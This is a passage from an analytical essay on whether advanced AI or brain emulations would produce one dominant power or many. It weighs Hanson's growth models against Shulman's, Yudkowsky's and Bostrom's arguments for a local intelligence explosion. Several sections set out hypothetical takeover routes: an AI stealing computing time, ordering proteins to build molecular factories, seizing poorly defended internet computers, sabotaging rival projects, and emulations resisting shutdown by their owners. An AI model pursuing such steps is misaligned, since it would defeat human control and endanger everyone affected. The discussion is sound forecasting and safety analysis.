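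| Number of copies | Training cost per copy | Wage that covers all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $10,010 |

With ten copies, the emulation is more expensive than the human. With 100,000, almost all of the wage pays for hardware, so the wage keeps falling as hardware gets cheaper. If hardware costs halve every two years, the last wage in the table falls to about $320 after ten years. An emulation could live on that, unlike a human lawyer, because it needs no food or housing beyond its computer.

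Wages fall this far only if suppliers compete. If one firm had the only emulated lawyers and fees stayed near $100,000, it could charge slightly less than a human lawyer and keep nearly $9 billion a year from its 100,000 copies. Low wages therefore result from having many suppliers, so Hanson can't use them as evidence that there would be many.

### The growth model

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculated what copyable workers would do to growth. The model covers any machine able to replace human labour, whether or not it emulates a brain. Total output is

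Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *U*. People can consume output or invest it in more capital, computers or machine workers. Computers and machine workers cost *P* per unit, and *P* falls steadily.

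While computer hardware is expensive, nobody buys machine workers. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and human wages rise with output per person. Once hardware is cheap enough to make machine workers worth buying, investors keep buying them until a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of hardware. With a constant interest rate, that return is proportional to the price of hardware, so wages fall as fast as hardware prices.

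Write *g* for a yearly growth rate and *d* for the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machines replace labour, output grows at

g(Y) = (g(A) + α × g(H) + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ)

Afterwards it grows at

g(Y) = (g(A) + (α + γ) × d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

The labour exponent α now multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices instead of slow population growth. The denominator also shrinks, because the economy can now use its output to make labour as well as machines.

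Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed the population grew 1.5% a year, general technology improved 1% a year, and computer prices halved every two years, which makes *d* about 35% a year. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, doubling output every 16 years, while the second gives 45%, doubling it every 18 months. When he raised the three exponents by a fifth and lowered technological growth to keep the starting rate about the same, the new doubling time was less than six months. If people insisted on human workers for some jobs, so that the exponent on human labour fell only to 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

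Hanson called these estimates conservative because he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. There, moving even a small part of labour's role to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more made growth accelerate without limit. Because the results are so sensitive to the size of this shift, the model is better for showing that growth could become very fast than for predicting how fast.

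The transition could also be quick. In a version of his model with many kinds of jobs, Hanson ranked jobs by people's advantage over computers and supposed that this advantage was three times as great three-quarters of the way up the ranking as a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew 22% a year, machines could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years.

The model assumes that competition sets wages and that investors can buy whatever pays best. It therefore supports Hanson's claim that growth could be explosive without being local, but it assumes, rather than shows, that ownership of the machines would be spread out.

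### Life in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book describes the society that such an economy might create. Slate Star Codex reports his estimate that today's machine shops and factories need one to three months to make as many machines as they already have. He thought that with further innovation the economy might double every year, month, week or even day. Trillions of ems could exist within a few years of the first.

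Employers would copy only the best workers, so most ems would descend from a few very able and hard-working people. Copies of the same person would form a "clan", which Hanson thought a natural unit for raising money, legal liability and political representation. The number of ems is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent powers. Bostrom had already asked in *Superintelligence* whether a clan might act as a single agent.

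Firms would copy workers in ways that have no close human equivalent. A hospital might save a surgeon em after one good night's sleep and start each day with a fresh copy. Another em might take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, did a day's work and then ended. Each copy would remember a life of leisure. Hanson expected many ems to regard ending such a copy as no worse than forgetting a party, partly because ems who minded would make fewer copies.

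Speed would divide this society geographically. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a one-hour flight as about forty days, so ems would travel little and crowd into extremely dense cities. Long-distance trade would also shrink, because if the economy doubled fast enough, goods could lose most of their value in transit. Ems running at different speeds would find it hard to talk to each other. Retired ems could run very slowly and live cheaply on their savings.

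Ordinary humans would be too slow to earn much, but anyone with capital could become very rich. If a person's holdings kept pace with an economy that doubled every 18 months, $50,000 would become about $5 million in ten years. In an Econlib summary of a conversation with Hanson, Bryan Caplan similarly wrote that humans would keep consuming well above subsistence, while the far more numerous machines would earn only enough to survive. People with no savings would not benefit unless somebody supported them, so in 1994 Hanson advised people to exchange some of their future wages for other assets.

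Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions were correct, and at least 10% overall. Even given these modest probabilities, Alexander found the level of detail hard to justify. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins's predictions from 1900 as an example of successful forecasting, but Alexander judged only eight of the 28 to be even somewhat correct.

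### Why Hanson expects many owners

In a November 2008 post collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson considered how the race to build the first emulation would go. He thought investors would ignore the idea while a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. Once the same chance cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

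Eventually one project would create an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful approach without starting again. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, and news of its success would also attract enormous investment to its competitors.

The leader would still have to make its emulation cheap. Hanson expected a few insights to bring large savings and thousands of small improvements to bring most of the rest. The first project to create an emulation might therefore not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to reach very low costs. Success would also depend on suppliers, marketing and regulators. Customers would need months or years to reorganise their work around emulations. Hanson thought a leading country might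 come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that greater dominance was unlikely without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

A one-year lead is a larger advantage when growth is faster. A project that began a year early and doubled every 18 months would be about 1.6 times as large as an equal rival when the rival began. If both doubled monthly, it would be 4,096 times as large. To defend his view, Hanson has to argue that a single project could not double monthly by itself, because such growth requires an economy full of factories and customers that have already adapted to emulations.

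### The sudden gain from the first working emulation

In his 2014 reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made an exception for emulations, which he thought could plausibly bring a sudden gain because almost-working ones "aren't very useful". An AI program that does half of a lawyer's tasks can earn money, but a nearly accurate emulation of a lawyer may be insane. Work on emulation could therefore produce little of value for decades and then suddenly produce a worker who can do almost any job.

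Hanson's main argument against a local explosion does not apply here, because an emulation project doesn't have to produce thousands of better modules. He writes that it might move a lot of intelligence "at once from humans to machines". His case for many owners therefore depends on rivals being close behind and on the first emulation being too expensive to have much immediate effect.

The cost of the first emulation affects how long competitors have to respond. James Miller suggested in the 2008 debate that a group with $300 million might rent about $3 billion worth of spare computing power for a thousand hours, just long enough to prove that it had an emulation. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. It would be a major scientific achievement but a poor worker, and it would be years before emulations became cheap. Miller still worried about those years, because he expected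 governments to spend trillions on rival projects and take risks in order to win.

Whether there would be such a delay depends on which component is ready last. If scanning and cell models are ready first, emulations appear as soon as anyone can afford the hardware, and they spread as it gets cheaper. If the cell models come last, hardware may already be cheap enough to run millions of fast copies when the first one works. Hanson recognised this in 1994, when he argued against delaying the technology. He warned that cheaper hardware would make the change more sudden and give the first uploads a bigger advantage, so that copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Slow progress in modelling even small brains makes it more likely that hardware will be cheap when emulation first works.

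The emulation scenario is therefore a counterexample to the claim that machine minds must lead to a single winner, because it shows how competition could survive their arrival. But it is only weak evidence against the idea that one project might win, since it involves a larger sudden gain than Hanson expects from ordinary AI.

### Shulman's case for a sudden takeoff

Carl Shulman pressed this weakness in the 2008 exchange. He observed that the first project to make an emulation cheaper than a human worker could use the emulations to improve its own software. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the simple model in which he expressed the idea. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulation software, *h* the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

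ds/dt = h × e(s)

Research makes the software more efficient, which lets the same hardware run more researchers, who do more research. If efficiency (*e*) rises in proportion to the stock of research (*s*), the stock grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the hardware. A project whose stock doubled once a year would double it about every five weeks if it had ten times as much hardware. If improvements become harder to find, *e* rises more slowly than *s* and growth slows. Shulman accepted that returns might diminish, but argued that a few thousand human researchers would have been making good progress until emulations arrived, so millions of fast copies of the best ones should still find many improvements.

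He thought a government could supply the hardware by handing over much of a country's server capacity. A private firm could earn the money by selling music, games and books made by fast emulations without revealing who had made them. It might also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

Hanson replied that Shulman had confused having wealth with being good at finding more of it. He argued that everyone with wealth can invest in research, and that a firm using its own emulations gives up the money it could have earned by renting them to others. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would get its researchers at wholesale prices while others paid retail. Hanson thought that if this were a large advantage, firms would already combine to buy from themselves, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller companies. Miller added that a rival with good long-term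 prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman said this assumed that lenders could trust contracts and that governments would not seize the technology.

Hanson is right that a project gives up revenue when it uses its emulations as its own workers instead of renting them out. But if the project believes that renting them out will reveal how to make them, that revenue is worth less than it looks, because competitors would soon enter the market and lower prices. The strength of Shulman's argument then depends on how long the project can multiply its research with emulations while keeping the method of making them secret.

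Shulman also worried that a project could scan a few people who shared an ideology, test copies of them exhaustively, and regularly replace those whose views drifted with saved earlier versions. Millions of such copies would make an unusually cohesive cartel. A national project might put them in charge of military robots, continue its research under the protection of a nuclear deterrent, and then extend its control to the rest of the world. Hanson answered that profit-seeking projects would choose people for sanity and earning power rather than fanatical loyalty, and that even twins and ideological allies quarrel. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and accused him of assuming that everyone would expect a total war.

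Shulman's reply was more moderate than the scenario that Hanson attacked. He thought peace was possible, but he doubted that governments would let private firms develop something that could make all human labour worthless and overturn the military balance. Hanson saw emulations as a cheaper way of doing work, which firms and countries would adopt for the usual reasons. Shulman seems more convincing here, at least if officials see the technology coming. But government control of one project would not by itself produce a single winner, because other governments could control projects too.

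### Would emulations respect human property?

Many owners could survive the race and still lose everything afterwards if trillions of poor ems decided to take capital from a few billion rich humans. In 1994, Hanson compared this to short people deciding to kill all the tall people. Short people could do it, but they know that another group might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He noted that violence is more common between groups who live apart, so he advised letting ems live, trade and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else, and warned against treating them as slaves. In his later book, he added that retired ems would be slow, rich and dependent on savings, so they would share humans' interest in secure property.

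Shulman thought the pressures would be much greater than in this comparison. In his 2008 example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice learn that a new programming language has made them obsolete. Their owner is about to switch them off and give their hardware to copies of Bob. The Alices have strong reason to resist, and most other ems are likely allies because they can expect the same fate. Shulman concluded that capital owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make ems obey. But reliable obedience would also help one group build a loyal army of copies and rule the world.

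Hanson answered that people in many poor societies have accepted early death and extreme inequality without living under totalitarian rule. He also suggested milder precautions. Owners could fit em bodies with devices to track and disable them, introduce new versions gradually, spread copies that would become obsolete at the same time across hardware in different places, train members of a clan in different skills, and choose ems with no history of revolt. If necessary, lenders could guarantee each em a cheap, slow retirement. He did not think any of this would lead to a world dictatorship. Shulman said he would need several more posts to explain his own model of how it might.

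Shulman also argued that humans could lose their wealth without a revolt. Modern states often redistribute wealth peacefully. If an em government divided everything equally among trillions of citizens who could live on almost nothing, each human's share would be too small to live on. Hanson's comparison with short and tall people does not address this case, because an equal division gives nobody a reason to fear being the next victim.

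In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested that employers might edit the minds themselves. Hanson expected small "tweaks", such as reducing sexual desire, and thought slavery would be uncommon because free workers are more productive and cost only subsistence wages. Alexander replied that an employer might control the part of a worker's brain that produces reward, or keep workers permanently on the equivalent of a stimulant. This would sharpen Shulman's dilemma, because humans' property would be safer from revolt, but whoever controlled the editing could have an army with no wish to disobey.

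### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the economics applies to any AI system that can replace a worker and run in many copies, since the growth model includes nothing specific to brains. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports a similar argument by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They say growth models generally predict accelerating growth if AI can substitute well enough for people, because more output then pays for more AI workers. If several suppliers compete to do a task, wages for it should also fall towards the cost of computing.

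The sudden gain is less likely with AI written from scratch, because an unfinished AI agent can already be useful. Its developer can sell it, and rivals can see what it does and respond. Hanson's view of gradual competition therefore fits this kind of AI better than the emulations he studied in detail.

His expectations about politics depend more on emulations having human minds. Emulations would bring friendships, family quarrels, a fear of setting bad precedents and long experience of living under law. They would also come from different people, even if most descended from a few. Developers might train AI agents to respect property, but they can't assume that an agent will do so for the reasons a human would. A million copies of one company's agent also don't add a million independent owners to the economy, since the company may still own and control them all. The number of powers therefore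 depends on how many companies and governments have comparable systems.

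## The case that one project could pull ahead

Several companies or governments could start with comparable AI systems and still end up with very unequal ones. Yudkowsky thought this likely, and Bostrom considered it a serious possibility. Both rely on the idea that an AI able to improve itself would grow in a way that no firm, country or earlier technology has.

### A mind that can improve itself

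Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. People have never been able to do much of this. Farming, science and computers made them more productive and helped them invent more, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy more computers and rewrite its own program, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than any in human history.

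He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Fermi's reactor had a ratio of 1.0006, and its reaction doubled as slowly as every two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached that ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

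For AI, a ratio below one would mean that improvements soon peter out. A ratio slightly above one would look like today's economy with a higher growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but he expects a ratio well above one, with returns that arrive quickly. In his illustration, the AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals computing time, neither of which requires a new factory. By the time these gains run out, it is smart enough to design proteins, which it orders by email from commercial laboratories and uses to build molecular factories that make much faster computers.

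Yudkowsky's main evidence for such high returns is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, yet humans are far more powerful. Evolution also took far longer to produce *Homo erectus*, an early human species, than to get from there to modern humans. He would therefore be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the modern human level.

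Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change in design can greatly increase power, but weaker evidence that such changes are easy to find. Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger among our ancestors. If so, the last steps toward human intelligence may have been harder than the short time they took suggests.

Natural selection also did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations, whereas an AI could use each improvement in its search for the next. Yudkowsky concludes that an intelligence explosion could start well before an AI surpassed people at everything. The AI might be excellent at programming and still poor at charming people. Yudkowsky's median guess is that starting an explosion would take much more ability than the automatic design programs of 2013 had, but significantly less than a fast team of copies of the mathematician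 John von Neumann would have.

Grace asked her reading group why intelligence should explode when money grows steadily, even though people also invest money to get more of it. One participant replied that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment. Another compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders cannot see. This comparison is more relevant to the dispute with Hanson, because it depends on the superintelligence keeping its gains to itself.

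### Would AI projects be like countries or like species?

Yudkowsky himself points out that if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further and further ahead, yet no country does. His explanation is that knowledge spreads across borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their useful new genes did not pass to chimpanzees. Discoveries might spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genes do within a species, and Yudkowsky describes both extremes in detail.

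| | One project pulls ahead | Progress stays spread out |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Leading projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Many, and most sell their innovations |
| Main source of improvement | Unshared changes to the AI's own program | Published research and a world economy of AIs |
| Very large AI systems | Act as a single agent | Split into parts with their own goals |
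| Gains late in the process | Turn a lead of days into a huge gap | Leave small leads small |

Whether projects share their discoveries depends partly on what a discovery is worth to someone who keeps it. Stephen King sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and spends the proceeds on other people's books, which benefits him much more than keeping the novel to himself would. But if a discovery would let its owner take over the world in five seconds, the owner would gain nothing by selling it for a billion dollars after one second. Yudkowsky finds five seconds implausibly short, but the same reasoning applies to longer periods, provided that using the discovery privately benefits the owner more than selling it and nobody else makes the discovery in the meantime.

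Grace offers the invention of writing as a counterexample. Writing could reasonably have seemed a good candidate for radically speeding up progress, but a lone inventor should probably not have hoarded it to gain power, because one person can do very little with an alphabet and nobody to write to. A new way of training AI would be less like writing if a project could apply it to a million copies of its own system.

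In comments from 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky gives two more reasons to doubt that projects would share. Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with other scientists because their goals were much like his, but AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate. Hardware is also harder to share than ideas. Many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

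Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects returns on reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh the other factors. A lesser reason was how much AI designs differed in 2013. He conceded some ground to Hanson on this point, because open-source chess programs had clearly progressed faster as a result of developers sharing improvements. Designs have since become more alike, and most leading systems are now large neural networks of the same general type, which weakens his lesser reason but doesn't affect the main one.

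One of his own examples has also been partly tested. In the spread-out scenario, nobody can solve 90% of protein structure prediction before somebody else can solve 88% of it. DeepMind's program AlphaFold opened a much larger lead than that in 2020. But in July 2021 an academic group published a program that performed almost as well, so the lead lasted less than a year.

Hanson took this part of Yudkowsky's report to confirm that Yudkowsky relied mainly on the importance of architecture, which Hanson had never found to matter much. But Yudkowsky's case doesn't need one brilliant architecture, because a project could also get high returns from thousands of small improvements if its own AI found them quickly and nobody else could use them. Hanson's argument that a small project can't produce enough improvements assumes that the number of its human staff limits how much work it can do.

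### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom puts a similar idea into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence further. The speed of improvement is proportional to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

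The effort comes from the system itself, from the project's staff, and from outsiders whose work the project can use. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, *c* the combined effort of staff and outsiders, and *R* the recalcitrance. If the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, then

dI/dt = (c + I) / R

The system passes the crossover when *I* exceeds *c*. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system eventually does nearly all the work, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, and the solution is exponential growth:

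I(t) = I(0) × e^(t/R)

Intelligence then doubles every 0.69 × R units of time. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be as short as seconds in some scenarios where the improvements were all in software.

In his other example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Before the system contributes much, constant outside effort doubles its intelligence every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. After the crossover the system grows at

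dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and each later one is shorter. In the equation, intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, though a real system would reach physical limits first.

The table compares this example with two others. In all three, the system starts at the crossover with the same recalcitrance and the same constant outside effort.

| Growth since the crossover | Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence |
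|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | Just under 18 months | 13.5 years | About 2,100 years |

Every column includes self-improvement, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. The result depends at least as much on how recalcitrance changes, which Bostrom acknowledged nobody knew much about. It also depends on the starting speed. If outside effort had been doubling the system's intelligence every month instead of every 18 months, all the times would be one-eighteenth as long, and growing a thousandfold at constant recalcitrance would take nine months.

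The equation describes a single system and omits its rivals. Suppose an identical project is six months behind and neither learns anything from the other. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower has grown only about fourfold if recalcitrance falls, but about 790-fold if it is constant. Exponential growth keeps the ratio between them nearly fixed, here at about 1.26, whereas the ratio increases without limit if the growth rate keeps rising. A lead therefore becomes decisive only if the growth rate keeps rising or the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

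Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might fall around the human level. Programmers might lack one key insight for a long time and then find it when everything else was ready. An AI with the reading comprehension of a ten-year-old and the speed of a machine could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. A program that ran on a single personal computer could run on thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars.

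Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that such easy gains would still be available. One asked why an AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Another suggested that less intelligent systems might be unable to read until some sudden change, but admitted that this change would need explaining. The doubters have been largely right about reading and hardware. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, and the leading projects already fill huge data centres. Bostrom had also allowed that the first human-level system might need supercomputers, which would be expensive for a project to add. His argument now depends more on AI systems doing AI research themselves.

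### The graph with flat baselines

Bostrom draws the takeoff as a graph of the capability of the world's most advanced AI system over time. The curve rises past a line for one ordinary adult, then past a higher line for all of humanity combined, and finally reaches a level he calls strong superintelligence. The crossover comes somewhere on the way up. *Superintelligence 6* suggests that he probably intended the shape as an example rather than a prediction.

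In his 2014 reply, Hanson objected to the two flat lines. The human line covers the technological aids people can use, including all the other software for sale. Hanson reasoned that the lines could be flat only if the project shared none of its innovations and everyone else's tools hardly improved. Under those conditions, the project would find it much easier to overtake the rest of the world.

But Bostrom makes the lines flat by definition. He fixes them at the abilities people had in 2014, and says the human line stays there even if people later become more capable. The lines are a fixed baseline, like 2014 dollars, and don't predict that human abilities will stop growing.

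Another form of Hanson's complaint still applies. A system that passes the upper line is more capable than humanity was in 2014, but the rest of the world, helped by other AI systems, may also have passed that line. If everyone else's capability doubled each year during a three-year takeoff, it would reach eight times the 2014 level. To show whether one project dominated, the graph would need a rising line for the rest of the world. The flat lines don't matter for a takeoff that lasts hours or days, because the world would hardly change in that time.

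Grace also pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Bostrom could answer that the project's own engineers are outside the system but inside the project. He thought their effort might exceed the useful contribution of all outsiders, since most outsiders are not working on that particular system. He added that in rare cases one project may have more relevant talent than the rest of the world combined, and gave the example of the Manhattan Project, which brought a large share of the best physicists to Los Alamos.

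This answer deals with Grace's point as she worded it but doesn't explain how the leader would pull away before the crossover. Until then, the leader is a group of human engineers with useful software, and a rival with similar people and money should progress about as fast. A large gap would have to open after the crossover or come from one project starting with far more resources.

### Leads in earlier technology races

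Bostrom looks at earlier races to estimate how large the gap between projects might be. He gives approximate figures for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
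| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, which would last days at most, and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several would probably go through a slow one together. A moderate takeoff could go either way. If it lasted a year, for example, only three of the six gaps would be longer than the takeoff.

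Two projects' takeoffs can also overlap and still finish far apart. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months early, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The leader would have those three months to disable the rival.

Gaps used to be much longer. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans didn't master porcelain until the eighteenth century, though Chinese craftsmen were making it by about AD 600. Bostrom accepts that knowledge now travels faster and that surveillance may shorten gaps further. He also considers mathematical discoveries, which may resemble AI more closely because they don't need new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key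 cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, which gave them a lead of some years before academics discovered the ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

Bostrom expects some gap to remain even if rivals watch each other closely, because a team that has chosen an inferior approach may need many months to switch to a better one. A participant in Grace's reading group asked why a team with access to its rival's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the rival's computers, and that the team might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. The length of such delays today would depend on what rivals can see and copy.

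### Did Bostrom assume a local explosion?

Hanson is too harsh in charging that Bostrom never argued for a local explosion. Bostrom argues that takeoff would be quick because AI systems would be easy to improve and the effort spent improving them would grow. He then points to how long past projects stayed ahead of their rivals to argue that a quick takeoff would probably leave one project alone in the lead.

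Bostrom also makes a weaker claim than Hanson attributes to him, which is that a local explosion would happen within weeks. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but a moderate takeoff can last years. His argument doesn't require the winner to be small either. He thought a lone hacker might succeed if a few basic principles were enough, but he also expected governments to try to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff. A government project could be large, as the Manhattan Project was, with about 130,000 workers at its peak.

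Bostrom compares leads from a world progressing at normal speed with a much faster takeoff, which works only if the leader speeds up and its rivals do not. If the takeoff is fast because the whole field has sped up, rivals will also copy and rediscover things faster, and a lead that once lasted three years might last three months.

In his book, Bostrom briefly gives some reasons to expect one project to pull ahead. He says a project that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest methods even when it learns about them, just as a racing cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the rider in front. He adds that a large AI system could have perfectly loyal parts, so rivals would find no unhappy employees to hire or bribe. The leader could also sabotage its competitors.

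These advantages mostly belong to a project that is already well ahead, so they help explain how a large gap could persist more than how it would open. Until the AI does nearly all the work, human employees can still leave and take the project's methods with them. Hanson was therefore wrong that the book contains no argument for a single winner, but right that it does little to explain why the gains would stay inside one project during this earlier stage, when this matters most.

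Some critics go further and say that a winner would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 post from a group that studies the future of AI, replies that a superintelligence could do this after an intelligence explosion. It concedes that industrialisation concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always enough of them to keep one another in check. The requirement is also too strict, because a project can stay ahead by adding a few secret improvements to everyone else's published work. But to turn a small lead into a large one, it would have to add private improvements faster than its earlier ones leaked out or became obsolete.

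### Why an AI might use an advantage that a government would not

Bostrom cites the United States during its nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, as a power that may have had a decisive strategic advantage but held back. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and von Neumann, wanted it to launch or threaten a first strike. Instead, it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

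Bostrom lists several restraints on human governments that might not apply to an AI. People usually value additional resources less as they acquire more, so a state will not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger. An AI might accept such a gamble. People also follow moral rules and social roles even when they would gain by breaking them, and they have learned from past revolutions that seizing power often turns out badly. An AI might lack these rules and roles, and might be better at predicting how an attempt to seize power would turn out.

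Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom thinks an AI that is a single unified agent would not have this problem.

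These contrasts show only that an AI could lack human restraint. Its goals would depend on how people had built and trained it. It might also not be a unified agent, since at one of Yudkowsky's two extremes, very large systems split into parts with their own goals. Grace adds that copies of one AI might belong to many different owners, so the AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still not act as one power.

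A government that controlled a superintelligence would still have most of its reasons for caution, but conquest might require much less sacrifice. Nuclear war would have required almost unthinkable sacrifices from the United States, even when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what a state would do if it could safely disarm all other countries at the press of a button, without killing anyone, or persuade most of those countries' citizens to give up their weapons. He thinks the state would be far more tempted to strike first, and that there might be no convincing moral objection if it meant to set up a fair world government by persuasion.

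## How Bostrom and Yudkowsky answered the prospect of several powers

Bostrom devoted chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes, in which no project gains a decisive strategic advantage. He considered them because several superintelligences might emerge without anybody planning it, or people might create several on purpose, hoping that the AIs would keep one another in check. He doubted that the resulting world would be attractive or stay divided for long.

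Bostrom argued that if a singleton forms, nearly everything afterwards depends on what it values. If several powers remain, the future also depends on how they trade, compete and threaten one another, so economics, game theory and evolutionary theory can help predict it. He started from Hanson's economy of cheap, copyable minds, with secure property and little regulation.

One of the fifteen chapters in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers multipolar outcomes. When Grace's reading group reached it in January 2015, she warned in *Superintelligence 17* that this small share probably didn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She described Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

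Her participants disagreed. One thought that several powers would arise only if someone worked to bring this about, because armed forces would use the first superintelligence to stop anyone else from getting one. Another replied that if the capability arrived in small steps, no one might ever have so large an advantage. A third expected an emulation economy to begin with many powers but thought that AI research might soon end this. Bostrom had described a similar route from many powers to one.

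### A second transition

Bostrom imagined that the first superintelligent workers might be emulations with many different owners. Some of these emulations would do AI research. There might be trillions of copies of the sharpest human researchers, some running far faster than a biological brain, and they might eventually build an AI that could improve itself. Its owner could then overtake all the other owners.

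Hanson's own forecast is compatible with this. In *The Age of Em* he thought that the age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as a thousand years or more. He did not claim to know what would come next, so his account of the emulation economy is a poor guide to whether power would stay divided through a second great change.

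Bostrom argues that speed makes a second transition dangerous. Suppose two projects come through the first transition three days apart, too short a lead to matter at the time. If research then runs a thousand times faster than it does today, a three-day lead equals about eight years of today's research. The leader might finish a decisive technology before its rival has properly begun.

Bostrom accepted that the leader would gain no extra advantage if know-how also spread to its rivals a thousand times faster. A breakthrough would therefore have to outpace the world around it, which is harder when that world is already changing quickly.

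So Bostrom again has to assume that one project can outpace everyone else, even though every rival in an emulation economy would also have tireless expert researchers. Anyone who accepts Hanson's argument about the human economy has at least as much reason to doubt a takeover in an emulation economy. One of Grace's participants suggested another obstacle, that nobody might have enough spare capital to fund the research if society kept sharing its wealth among a growing population.

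Repeated transitions strengthen Bostrom's argument, though. A singleton could presumably prevent later challenges, whereas a world of several powers would remain one only if no new breakthrough produced a singleton. If each of five successive transitions independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing a singleton, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%.

Bostrom also thought that a leader would be more willing to use its advantage after the first transition, because it could get superintelligent advice about its options and would have less to fear from retaliation. An aggressor that lost nine-tenths of its population of digital minds could restore them from backups.

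### Groups of copies that act as one agent

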